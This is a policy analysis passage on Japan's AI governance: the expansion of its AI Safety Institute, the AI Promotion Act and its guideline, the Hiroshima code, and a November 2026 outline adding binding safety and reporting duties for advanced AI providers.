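On 19 December 2025, the LDP called for J-AISI to double its staff from 30 to 60 as a first step, with the British institute as the benchmark. It also wanted every ministry to send staff, salaries above civil service levels for specialists, and steady funding instead of one-off sums. On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. She had opened the first meeting of the institute's ministries in 2024, when she was minister for science and technology policy.

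The government put ¥8.8 billion for J-AISI into the 2025 supplementary budget, about 23 times the sum from the year before. Staffing was set to grow more slowly. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan called for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the prime minister's figure. The Cabinet Office was also arranging for ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Such loans add staff quickly, but the institute loses the officials' experience when they leave.

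The plan would also change what J-AISI does. The institute would build a facility for evaluating models and use it to test whether they can be misused, including for making chemical or biological weapons. Such weapons are one of the seven groups of risk in the Hiroshima code, and the one where companies can rely least on general business guidance. The Cabinet Office's stated reasons for the change are national security, cyberattacks by AI and the example of other institutes, and it does not cite the code.

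On 22 October 2026, at the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara told the responsible minister to strengthen J-AISI further and to review the relevant laws, including the AI Promotion Act (Prime Minister's Office, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, 2026). He gave no staffing or budget figures and specified no new powers. He listed AI governance among the matters for the government to settle soon after the new year.

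### Whether it can check developers' claims

Officials largely accept the objection that J-AISI is too small to verify what a large developer claims about its models. METI writes in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that thin staffing and a small budget have left the institute without adequate safety and security functions.

The government's response is to expand J-AISI and let it draw on outside expertise. Under the April plan, officials, companies and the five partner bodies would develop benchmarks together, and J-AISI would become able to run evaluations itself. The Cabinet Office says this combines the best of three foreign approaches: government testing in Britain and the US, legal rules in the EU, and open research communities in countries such as Singapore. Sharing the work makes sense because Japan's expertise is spread across several institutes that J-AISI has so far been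 unable to coordinate. But companies that help write a benchmark will know how to do well on it, so J-AISI would also need its own tests that developers have not seen.

More staff alone would not give J-AISI access to models. The British institute is already the size that Takaichi wants for J-AISI, and it still depends on developers' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that its access to unreleased ones has come under threat. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, so voluntary access can achieve a good deal while it lasts. J-AISI could hope for similar results if it had the staff and developers agreed, but it could do little about a developer that refused unless the review of the AI Promotion Act produced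 a legal right to test.

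## The AI Promotion Act, its guideline and the plan for binding duties

The AI Promotion Act was less than eighteen months old when the government ordered a review of it. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles are about promoting AI through research, shared computing facilities, training and a national plan. One of the few articles about risk covers the Hiroshima texts, but only under the general term "international norms".

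### How "Hiroshima" became "international norms"

In July 2024, the government set up a study group under the AI Strategy Council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. J-AISI's director, Murakami, was its deputy chair. The group took evidence from 15 companies, scholars and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. The council and the study group agreed on the substance of their interim report on 26 December. On the same day, according to Jiji Press, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to bring a bill to the Diet soon. The final version of the interim report followed on 4 February 2025.

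The summary of the panel's report proposed a national guideline "conforming to the Hiroshima AI Process". The body of the report used looser wording, asking for a guideline that reflects the intent of international norms "such as" the Hiroshima Process. Article 13 of the Act follows the looser wording but leaves out the name. It says the state is to prepare a guideline in line with the intent of international norms, so that people develop and use AI appropriately. The Japanese text does not mention Hiroshima in the articles on basic principles and international cooperation either.

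The drafters had the Hiroshima process in mind. In January 2025, the Cabinet Office explained the bill article by article in a paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The officials named the Hiroshima guiding principles for all AI actors and the code of conduct as existing examples of international norms. They added that future norms could also count, which is a practical reason for general wording, since the Diet need not amend the Act whenever governments agree on something new. By "intent" they meant the aims and reasons behind a norm as well as its main points, so a guideline can satisfy Article 13 without reproducing any of the code.

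The same officials also had to justify a guideline without legal force. They argued that a non-binding guideline was acceptable because existing international norms do not necessarily require states to impose binding rules on their citizens. The fact that the Hiroshima texts were voluntary thus became an argument for keeping the Japanese guideline voluntary. This was probably not the main reason for doing so, since Japan had long preferred soft law, but officials could not have made the argument if the G7 agreement had been binding.

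### What the Act compels

Article 7 is the closest the Act comes to a binding rule for companies. Businesses "must cooperate" with the AI measures of national and local governments, while research bodies and citizens need only try to. The term "business" covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who intends to use AI commercially. Under the same article, businesses should also try to use AI actively, which is unusual for a law also meant to address risk.

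Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights, and gives firms guidance, advice and information based on its findings. The article does not allow it to order a company to do anything. One Asia Lawyers Group notes that Article 7 is in substance the only provision addressed to companies and that the Act contains no penalties. Companies therefore have a legal duty to cooperate that the authorities have no means of enforcing.

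The panel had given its reasons for this design in its interim report. It accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but thought Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that new rules might make them unnecessarily hesitant about research and new services. It wanted regulation only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. It also argued that a statutory duty would influence firms, including foreign ones, even without a penalty.

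Public opinion gave the panel less support. The panel cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. These figures fit badly with Ichikawa's explanation that the Japanese public has little desire for precautionary rules.

The panel also cited the Hiroshima Process in calling for limits on how officials request information from companies. It wrote that officials should respect the rule of law, due process and privacy, which the G7 had affirmed in the Process. It did not want them to use their discretion arbitrarily or deter companies from legitimate work.

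It left the most extreme risks largely to later work. It asked the ministries concerned to consider what more they should do about AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Its table matching risks to existing Japanese laws listed "none" for losing control of a human-level AI.

### The Article 13 guideline

On 19 December 2025, the prime minister and cabinet, sitting as the AI Strategic Headquarters, adopted the guideline that Article 13 calls for. The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) states that its aim is to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts". This aim would be hard to reconcile with an argument that Article 7 obliges companies to cooperate with the guideline as one of the state's measures.

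The guideline applies to national and local governments, research bodies, businesses and citizens. Its core is a list of ten elements that cover the same subjects as the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business. The ministers based them on the 2019 Social Principles, so the core of the guideline comes from older Japanese policy.

The guideline refers to the Hiroshima process outside that core. In the statement of purpose, the ministers present the guideline as building on Japan's record of leading the process, and they recount its history in a footnote. In the part for businesses, they tell companies that develop and provide AI to use international norms, citing the Hiroshima code and the principles for all AI actors in a footnote as examples. In another footnote, they suggest the reporting framework and an international standard for AI management systems as ways to manage AI risks,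 and present higher corporate value as a possible benefit of disclosure.

A footnote on risk also closely follows the wording of the Hiroshima code's first action, though the ministers don't name the code there. They call it desirable to combine varied internal tests with independent external ones, using techniques such as red-teaming. They make this request of everyone, although the G7 had written it for developers of advanced AI systems.

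The guideline covers cyberattacks and fraud but does not discuss biological weapons, models that copy themselves or the protection of model weights, so a frontier developer would still have to consult the code itself on such matters. The guideline is more specific than the code about training data. Developers and businesses should show the websites or other sources behind an AI's output, and respond as far as possible when someone asks what data they trained it on. Companies whose AI has a large social impact should also consider how to return some of the benefit to owners of intellectual property. The G7 did not ask for anything like this last measure, which probably reflects pressure from Japanese authors and publishers.

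The ministers gave the guideline some authority over other soft law, since they want other domestic AI guidelines revised to match its intent.

### Watermarks in the code and in the guideline

The two texts can be compared most closely on how to identify AI-generated content, the subject of the code's seventh action.

| Point | Hiroshima code | Article 13 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Developers of advanced AI systems | Research bodies and businesses that develop or provide any AI |
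| What they should do | Develop and deploy ways to authenticate content and trace its origin | "Strive to develop" ways to tell whether AI made something, and use them |
| Condition | Where technically feasible | As necessary |
| Data on origin | Should identify the service or model, but need not identify the user | No detail |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | Encouraged, for example through labels | Not mentioned |

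The guideline probably draws on the code here. Both texts mention watermarks, records of origin and APIs. APIs are interfaces that let one program query another, in this case to check whether a particular model produced an image. They are oddly technical for a guideline that also addresses ordinary citizens, and the study group had not mentioned them when it discussed watermarks.

The guideline covers far more companies than the code but sets a weaker standard for each. The code's phrase "where technically feasible" leaves a developer with one excuse, which outsiders can test by checking whether competitors watermark their images. Under the guideline, each company can decide for itself what is "necessary". The ministers also tied the measure to limiting the spread of false information, a narrower purpose than the G7's aim of letting users recognise any AI content. The study group had noted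 that other countries were starting to require labels by law, but recommended only that Japan watch them.

### The Basic Plan and the promise of review

The cabinet adopted the third part of the system, the AI Basic Plan, on 23 December 2025 under Article 18 of the Act. *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (Tsuda and Fujii, 2026), a newsletter of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, lists the plan's three principles: to combine innovation with attention to risk, to respond quickly to change, and to treat domestic and foreign policy as one. The plan sets the direction of government policy and creates no duties for companies. The Cabinet Office had intended it to put the Act's basic principles into practice. One of these is international cooperation, which Cabinet Office officials explained by citing Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process.

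Prime Minister Takaichi wanted a fuller plan, including institutional reform, by the following summer. The cabinet adopted it on 14 July 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group reports that, in the plan, the government promised an "active and continuous review" of its AI rules, including the Act.

### Firms that did not cooperate

That review began in earnest on 28 October 2026, when a Cabinet Office working group on the legal framework held its first meeting. Some members already doubted Article 16. According to 日本時事新聞, the minutes record the view that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Members also pointed out that Article 16 assumes harm has already happened, so it is unclear whether officials can use it to ask about a danger before it causes harm. Japan also had no rules for the stage when a company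 is still building and testing a model, because its sector-specific laws apply closer to the point of use.

In its draft outline of 18 November, the group said that the state had conducted inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. 日本時事新聞, which reported the outline, notes that the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

It is hard to say how serious the refusals were because the group gave no numbers, and most companies may well have answered. But even a few refusals weaken the panel's theory that a statutory duty would carry weight without a penalty. These companies had apparently ignored the one duty the Act places on them, and the government could do nothing about it except change the law. The refusals are also relevant to the Hiroshima code's fourth action, on sharing information about risks.

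Four of the working group's seven members had sat on the council or the study group that wrote the 2025 report.

### The amendment outlined in November 2026

The group still rejected any general regulation of AI development or use, and wanted existing laws and guidelines to deal with most risks. Officials saw a strong need for hard law only where a highly capable AI system carries one of three specified risks: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society.

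| Subject | The Act today | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Providers of highly capable AI must take them |
| Information | Businesses must cooperate, with no penalty for refusing | Providers must report serious harm and answer the state's requests for reports |
| State powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or orders |
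| J-AISI | No role in the Act | A larger role, not yet defined |

The penalties would be what the group calls "indirect". A provider that neglected safety would be punished only if officials noticed the problem and told it to act, and it then failed to comply. The outline is not quite consistent about when a penalty would apply, since one passage refers to ignoring a recommendation and another to breaking an order.

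This design suits a field in which nobody can list the right safety measures in advance. It also makes enforcement depend on what officials know. If a provider hid a weakness that had not yet caused serious harm, someone in government would need to be able to find it, most obviously J-AISI. The group wanted to expand the institute's role but did not settle how far, so it is still undecided whether J-AISI could demand access to a model that a developer refused to share.

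The group takes it as given that the duties would cover foreign AI services if people use them to a certain extent in Japan. Companies that build another firm's model into their own products would probably not bear the full duties, because the group thinks it more reasonable to place these on the original provider. The group set no capability threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and California and some other US states set their threshold at 10^26. One member of the group objected that developers will need less and less computation to reach the same ability, so Japan should also measure what models can do.

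Enforcing the duties abroad may be the hardest part of the plan. Several members feared that if Japan could not make foreign providers comply, the burden would fall on domestic ones. The 2025 panel had suggested going through a foreign company's Japanese branch or representative. That could work for Google or OpenAI, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, if its developer is unknown. The group listed such models as a problem to consider.

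The amendment would make parts of the Hiroshima code's first, second and fourth actions binding on a small number of providers, which the code allows governments to do. Watermarks, public transparency reports and the rest of the code would stay voluntary. The group justified the change mainly by citing the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks since the start of 2026 and the laws of the EU and California.

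On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and that the government hoped to complete it early and submit it to the Diet. The working group's outline from nine days earlier included neither the size of the penalties nor a submission date.

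### What the companies want

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan are confidential. 日本時事新聞 summarised three of the other four.

Google warned against a rigid approach to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. It argued that any incident reports should fit Japan's existing system for cyber incidents and be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or home country and whether or not it publishes its model weights. The group accepted the point about duplicate reporting but not the limit to actual harm, because it wants the government to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm is only a possibility.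 That seems right for these risks, since a report filed after a successful biological attack would come too late to prevent it.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, asked officials to request only the information they need and to protect trade secrets. It shared the worry about foreign competitors and wanted rules that work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located.

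Anthropic Japan went furthest in favour of binding rules. It called voluntary efforts by AI developers insufficient and supported clear duties and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It thought the law should cover serious incidents and a risk report every six months, among other things. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima framework count towards the reporting that Japanese law would require.

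That proposal would give companies their first legal reason to file a Hiroshima report. It would also save effort for developers that already report elsewhere, such as Anthropic. The framework could replace some routine reporting if Japanese officials checked the answers, but a yearly public report cannot supply the specific facts, some of them confidential, that a government needs within days of an incident.
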